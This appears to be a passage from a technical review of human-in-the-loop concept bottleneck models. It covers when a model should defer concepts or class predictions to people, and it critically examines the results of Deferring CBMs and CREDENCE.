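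They also tested the practice of entering 0 for a concept that the annotator couldn't see. They used only images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. Chauhan and colleagues similarly recorded "uncertain" findings in the chest x-rays as absent. Such labels may be especially common under a policy that selects uncertain concepts.

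Disagreement between people causes a different problem. In photograph C, people split evenly over whether the tail is long. If "long tail" has a weight of 3 and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, one person's "yes" raises the class score by 1.5 and another's "no" lowers it by 1.5. The standard deviation from the start of this section is large, but here it measures how much the decision depends on whom the system asks. In photograph B, where the species is unfamiliar but the long tail is obvious, the same formula measures how much the model can learn from the answer. A policy that uses only the probability and the weight gives both photographs the same priority.

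The right correction for photograph C depends on what the concept's value is supposed to mean. If the value is the majority opinion, the system has to ask several people. If it is the share of people who would say "long", then 0.5 is already correct. For a concept such as "this post insults me", the user's own answer is the correct value, even if other people disagree.

Where there is a correct value, a policy could also allow for the chance r that the person will know it. For a concept at 0.5, a system that gives the answer its proper weight would replace 0.5 with r or 1 − r instead of 1 or 0. The class score then moves by

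|w| (r − 0.5)

With a weight of 3, this value is 1.35 for photograph B if the person is right 95% of the time. For photograph A, where leaves hide the tail, the value is zero if the person can only guess. The policies above all assume that r is 1, but the answers that Collins and colleagues collected suggest that r varies with the person and the concept.

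## When should a model hand a concept or a decision to a person?

Policies for choosing which concepts to check assume that a person is available and has time to check some. In practice, a system first has to decide whether to involve a person at all. It can hand over a single concept or the whole class prediction, and researchers call both deferral.

A model can defer to a person when it is uncertain, or when the person is more likely than the model to be right. Both rules would defer photograph B, where the species is unfamiliar to the model but anyone can see the long tail. Only the first would defer photograph A, where leaves hide the tail from the person as well as the model. *DeCoDe* (2025), which proposes a concept-based deferral system, criticises earlier systems for treating deferral as a safe fallback, since people's performance varies with their expertise and familiarity with the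 task.

### Comparing the model with the person

The second approach is known as learning to defer. Its starting point is the zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If each deferral also costs λ, the expected losses are

model answers: 1 − c

person answers: λ + (1 − h)

where c is the model's confidence in its best answer, assumed to be calibrated, and h is the chance that the person is right about this input. Deferring has the lower loss when

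h − c > λ

The cost λ expresses the person's time in units of mistakes. At λ = 0.05, twenty deferrals cost as much as one wrong answer.

| Confidence c | Person's accuracy h | Cost λ | Loss if the model answers | Loss if the person answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Defer |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Don't defer |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Don't defer |
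| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Defer |

A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would defer the third case before the fourth, when it should defer the fourth first. The model is very unsure in the third case, but the person would do even worse. In the fourth, the model is fairly confident, but the person is almost never wrong.

If people were equally accurate on every input, the two approaches would be the same, because h − λ would be a fixed threshold on the model's confidence c. They differ because some inputs are harder for people than others, and many of these are also hard for the model. In photograph C, people split almost evenly over whether the tail is long. If the correct answer is the majority opinion, one person matches it only about half the time, so asking one person isn't worthwhile even when λ is small.

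The rule needs good estimates of both c and h. A concept predictor with underconfident probabilities, like the standard CBM that Debole and colleagues tested on drawn shapes, would hand over many concepts that it should keep. The estimate of h has to come from people's past answers, which may not reflect the accuracy of the next person to answer. Suppose a system learned from a specialist who is right 95% of the time, and a trainee who is right 60% of the time takes over. At λ = 0.05, the system will still defer cases in which its confidence is 0.7, and the trainee will make more mistakes on them than the model would have.

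### A "defer" output for every concept

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply this rule inside a CBM. They object that ordinary CBMs rely on a person who notices when a concept needs correcting and always corrects it properly. A Deferring CBM adds a "defer" output, written ⊥, to each concept predictor and to the class predictor. A yes-or-no concept therefore has three outputs: present, absent and defer. When "defer" has the highest score, the system uses the person's answer. The class predictor receives a mixture of the model's concept values and the person's, and can also defer the choice of class to the person.

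The loss that Pugnana and colleagues would ideally minimise adds up the zero-one losses for all the concepts and the class:

Σ [ 1(model answers and is wrong) + 1(model defers) × (λ + 1(person is wrong)) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An error about one of 112 bird concepts counts as much as an error about the species. The formula also leaves out a concept's influence on the class, so the model may defer a concept that has no effect on the decision. The policies for choosing which concepts to check were meant to avoid this. Every deferral also carries the same penalty, although Pugnana and colleagues expect people to find concepts easier to supply than the class.

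Minimising this loss directly is intractable, so they train with a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Let s be the probabilities that a predictor assigns to its outputs, including "defer", and let k be the correct answer. Without a deferral cost, the surrogate for one concept is

−log s(k) − 1(person is right) × log s(⊥)

The first term rewards the correct answer, and the second rewards deferring when the person is right.

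To see why this works, suppose that a group of photographs look the same to the model, that 70% of them have the label "long tail", and that the person is right about 80% of them. The loss is lowest when the scores for present, absent and defer are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.8. Scaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the model defers. If instead 55% have the label and the person is right half the time, the scores are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the model answers "present".

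With a deferral cost, the surrogate becomes

−log s(k) − (1 − λ) × 1(person is right) × log s(⊥) − λ × 1(person is wrong) × Σⱼ log s(j)

where j runs over the ordinary answers. The best scores for the most common answer and for "defer" are now in the ratio c + λ(1 − h) to (1 − λ)h. The second is larger exactly when h − c > λ, which is the rule from the start of this section. For the first row of the table, the two quantities are 0.71 and 0.76, so the model defers. For the second row, they are 0.73 and 0.68, so it answers. Pugnana and colleagues used a variant of this loss in their experiments, but it aims at the same rule.

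### What the consistency proof requires

A surrogate loss is consistent if whatever minimises it also minimises the original loss. Other researchers had already proved consistency for a single prediction. Pugnana and colleagues extend the result to the summed loss over several predictions, provided that each prediction has its own parameters. If x and y are separate sets of parameters, minimising f(x) + g(y) is the same as minimising f(x) and g(y) separately. With shared parameters, a change that improves the prediction of "long tail" can worsen the prediction of "yellow belly", and the best compromise for the surrogate may not be the best one for the original loss.

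This puts two restrictions on training. The class loss must not affect the concept predictors, which rules out joint training. The concept predictors also can't share parameters, although most CBMs for images use one network for all the concepts. Pugnana and colleagues get around the second restriction by training a shared image network, freezing it, and then training a separate small predictor for each concept on the network's outputs.

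Pugnana adds in *Paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025* that the proof assumes the concepts are independent. A Deferring CBM therefore doesn't learn, as a stochastic CBM can, that a person's answer about a bird's yellow belly may also show whether its crown is yellow. It may ask a person about both when one answer would have been enough.

Consistency also describes what happens at the minimum of the loss, so it doesn't guarantee that a predictor trained on limited data will make good decisions. In independent training, the class predictor learns from true concept values, so it can learn to defer when those values leave the class unclear, but it isn't trained on wrong values. If the concept predictors wrongly output values that resemble a different species, the class predictor may confidently name that species instead of deferring.

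### Experiments with perfect and fallible people

Pugnana and colleagues tested the design on three datasets, with different assumptions about the people:

| Dataset | People's answers about concepts | People's answers about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Always right in the main test | Always right in the main test |
| CIFAR-10H (everyday objects and animals) | Always right | Real human labels |
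| CUB (birds) | Sometimes wrong | Always right |

The last two rows follow the preprint's description of the set-up, which is consistent with its discussion of the CUB results. Two figure captions in the preprint reverse these rows.

The synthetic dataset had 1,000 examples, of which 200 were for testing. When λ was below 0.05, the model deferred every class prediction, so the 100% accuracy was the person's. If the person is always right, the rule defers whenever confidence is below 1 − λ, so near-total deferral is expected when λ is very small.

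As λ rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the Deferring CBM's class coverage (the share of class predictions it made itself) rose from 30% to 83%. Coverage rose from 6% to 55% for a deferring black box, an ordinary network that can hand the class prediction to a person but has no concepts. The two models had similar accuracy over roughly this range. Class coverage overstates the Deferring CBM's independence, because a person may also have supplied concepts for predictions counted as its own.

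CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 images with both correct labels and labels from human annotators. Pugnana and colleagues gave each class values for 16 broad concepts, which don't distinguish a deer from a cat. This is the same problem as in Havasi and colleagues' cat-and-dog example. A model that can defer only concepts can't solve it, but one that can also defer the class can. With no deferral cost, the results were as follows:

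| Model | Class accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deferring CBM | 98.4% |
| Deferring black box | 94.7% |
| CBM that can defer only the class | 91.9% |
| CBM that can defer only concepts | 90.7% |

The gap between the first and last rows supports the argument for deferring the class when the concept list is incomplete. The comparison with the black box is much less fair, because the Deferring CBM could get help from people on the concepts, which they always labelled correctly, while the black box could get only class labels, which could be wrong. The CBM that, like the black box, got help only on the class was 2.8 points less accurate than the black box.

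Results at a cost of zero also don't show how much work the people did. The Deferring CBM made 81.6% of the class predictions itself, but when people's concept answers are perfect and free, the rule favours deferring every concept the model is less than certain about. At λ = 0.5, its accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary CBM's and below the black box's 87.8%.

On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible people by drawing concept answers at random, based on how certain the original annotators said they were. At λ = 0.05 or less, the model deferred almost every species prediction. It made 74.6% of these predictions itself at λ = 0.10 and 88.9% at λ = 0.50, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%. Over this range, the full model identified species no better than the version that could defer only species predictions. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring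 concepts to people who may be wrong about them has no advantage.

Fallible people can still be worth asking about a concept. If they are right 90% of the time and the model's confidence is 0.6, the rule would recommend asking them whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.3. In the audit of CUB, however, the annotators matched the species labels only about 82% of the time, so the simulated people were probably less accurate than the model on most concepts, and the rule would then rarely recommend asking them.

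The simulated people also always knew the species but were often wrong about its features. This is an odd combination because CUB assigns concept labels by species, so anyone who could name the species could look up all 112. It also makes it hard for concept deferral to add anything.

In the preprint's abstract, Pugnana and colleagues present more deferral as the trade-off for high performance, but in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they describe the models as deferring only when needed. The preprint's wording fits its results at low λ better. How much deferral is "needed" depends on λ, which someone has to choose before training.

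### Explaining why a model deferred

Most deferral systems use the model's confidence or internal representation to decide whether to defer. *DeCoDe* argues that these signals don't show users why the model deferred. In a Deferring CBM, the class predictor receives only concept values, so a user can change those values and see whether the class prediction or the decision to defer changes.

Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with a CUB photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow. At λ = 0.1, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts. Some of these were hard to judge from the picture: grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its bill wasn't clearly cone-shaped, and its back was barely visible. They compared three sets of concept values:

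- With the model's own values for every concept, it predicted the wrong species.
- With the person's answers for the five deferred concepts, it predicted the right one.
- With the correct labels for all 112 concepts, it predicted the right species with more confidence.

The person's five answers changed the decision without anyone having to check the other 107 concepts. The model named the species itself in this example, so the example doesn't explain why a class is deferred, but the same comparison could help find the cause when the model does defer. If the model stops deferring when it gets the correct concept values, errors in the concepts caused the deferral. If it still defers, correcting the values won't help, perhaps because the listed concepts don't distinguish the species well enough.

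Two other examples in the preprint resemble the second case. The simulated person was still wrong about some concepts that the pictures didn't show, such as the upper tail or the colour of the belly. Pugnana and colleagues argue that the model was right to defer the species in these examples because correcting the concepts wouldn't have been enough to identify it. They also accept that perfect concept corrections are only an ideal.

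Concept values can't fully explain a decision to defer, because it also depends on the person. In the last row of the table at the start of this section, the model has a confidence of 0.9 but defers because the person is right 99% of the time. A display that listed doubtful concepts would suggest a problem with the picture, even though the model deferred because of the person's skill. Showing the model's confidence next to its estimate of the person's accuracy would be more informative. With the surrogate loss that has no deferral cost, a user can recover that estimate from the "defer" score. For example, a score of 0.44 corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 0.44 / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.8.

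The sparrow example also shows the effect of giving every deferral the same penalty. At λ = 0.1, deferring five concepts adds a penalty of 0.5, while deferring the species would have added 0.1 and, in this experiment, always given the right answer. Deferring the concepts makes sense only if someone needs an accurate description of the bird as well as its name.

### Four responses to two kinds of uncertainty

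The deferral rule doesn't use the reason for the model's uncertainty. The two credal models from 2026 do, on the disputed assumption that their scores can tell ignorance from ambiguity. Mukherjee and colleagues, with CREDENCE, divide inputs into four groups by whether each score is above or below its median, and recommend a different response for each. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues recommend the same four responses for their model with separate uncertainty heads:

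1. If both scores are low, the system accepts the prediction automatically.
2. If only the epistemic score is high, the developers collect more training data. CREDENCE's example is a review that praises the lobster and calls the service terrible, which is clear to a reader but which the model misclassified.
3. If only the aleatoric score is high, the system sends the input to a person for review. The example is the one-word review "Disappointing."
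4. If both scores are high, the system abstains, as with "Been there many times."

The table gives the model's accuracy in each group. For the question-answering dataset MAQA\*, the number of questions is in brackets. Semantic entropy is a baseline that measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary.

| Response | CREDENCE, CEBaB reviews | Separate heads, MAQA\* | Semantic entropy, MAQA\* |
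|---|---|---|---|
| Automate | 78.8% | 76% (119) | 78% (198) |
| Collect data | 56.6% | 66% (136) | 61% (52) |
| Review | 85.7% | 83% (127) | 79% (53) |
| Abstain | 65.3% | 60% (118) | 55% (197) |

The CREDENCE paper labels its figures as changes in accuracy, but they are almost certainly plain accuracies, because they average 71.6%, which is the overall accuracy of the RoBERTa version on CEBaB.

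On MAQA\*, the separate heads divide the questions into four groups of similar size, while semantic entropy puts 79% of them in "automate" or "abstain". Two uncorrelated scores split near their medians always produce four groups of similar size, even if both are random numbers. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues treat the more even division as evidence that their scores support more useful decisions, but that evidence has to come from the accuracies.

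Those accuracies don't clearly favour the separate heads. Accuracy is about 80% across the groups with a low epistemic score and 63% across those with a high one. For semantic entropy, the figures are 78% and 56%, so this baseline separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better here, although it did worse in the paper's main error-detection test. The numbers also don't match other parts of the paper. The four groups contain 500 questions, but the paper lists 468 test questions for MAQA\*. The group accuracies imply an overall accuracy of 71%, but the main results give 63.5%.

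Splitting at the median also has a practical disadvantage when the scores are unrelated, because the system then automates about a quarter of the inputs no matter how good the model becomes. Under the rule h − c > λ, the system can automate more inputs as the model improves.

### Sending the model's best predictions to a person

In both papers, the cases sent for review are the ones the model gets right most often. With CREDENCE, the model classifies 85.7% of these cases correctly, compared with 78.8% of the cases it would automate, so reviewing them is a poor way to catch mistakes. At λ = 0.05, sending them all to reviewers would reduce the expected loss only if the reviewers were right more than 90.7% of the time, even though these are supposed to be the texts on which people disagree.

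The "collect data" group is a much better candidate for deferral. The model is right on 56.6% of these reviews, so at the same cost a person would need to be right only 61.6% of the time. If the low aleatoric score is accurate, most readers would find these reviews easy. Collecting training data may improve the model later, but it doesn't provide an answer for the review that has just come in or for the unfamiliar bird in photograph B.

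CREDENCE's abstentions are also hard to justify as a way of avoiding errors, because the model is more accurate on the "abstain" group than on the "collect data" group. The reverse is true on MAQA\*.

Mukherjee and colleagues don't justify review by the risk of error. They recommend it because people with a stake in the decision may legitimately disagree, even when the model's prediction matches the label. This is a reasonable purpose for some decisions. A moderator might want a person to decide whether a contested post is insulting, even if the model is good at predicting the majority's opinion. The zero-one loss can't represent this purpose, because it counts only matches with a single correct answer. A designer could add a benefit b for having a person make a contested decision, and defer when

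h − c + b > λ

If the reviewer is no more accurate than the model, review is worthwhile only when b is greater than λ. A designer who wrote the benefit down would at least have to say how much human judgement is worth when it doesn't reduce errors.

The reviews in CREDENCE's third group may not involve this kind of disagreement. "Disappointing." is negative, so readers would probably agree about the overall sentiment, but they can't tell whether the food, the service or something else disappointed the customer. The high aleatoric score may only reflect "unknown" answers about these concepts, and a person who reads the same word has no more information about the food than the model does.

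Some of the ambiguous questions in the second paper raise a similar problem. The answer to "Who is the US president?" depends on the date. A reviewer can look up the answer for any date, but only the person who asked can say which date they meant, so it is better for the model to ask them.

Researchers could use CEBaB's individual annotations to find out which groups are worth handing to people. For each concept, they could calculate how often one annotator's answer matches the majority answer of the others in each of the four groups. That would give an estimate of h to compare with the model's accuracy on the same concept. If people did much better than the model on the "collect data" group and no better on the "review" group, a system meant to reduce errors should send people the first group and automate the second.
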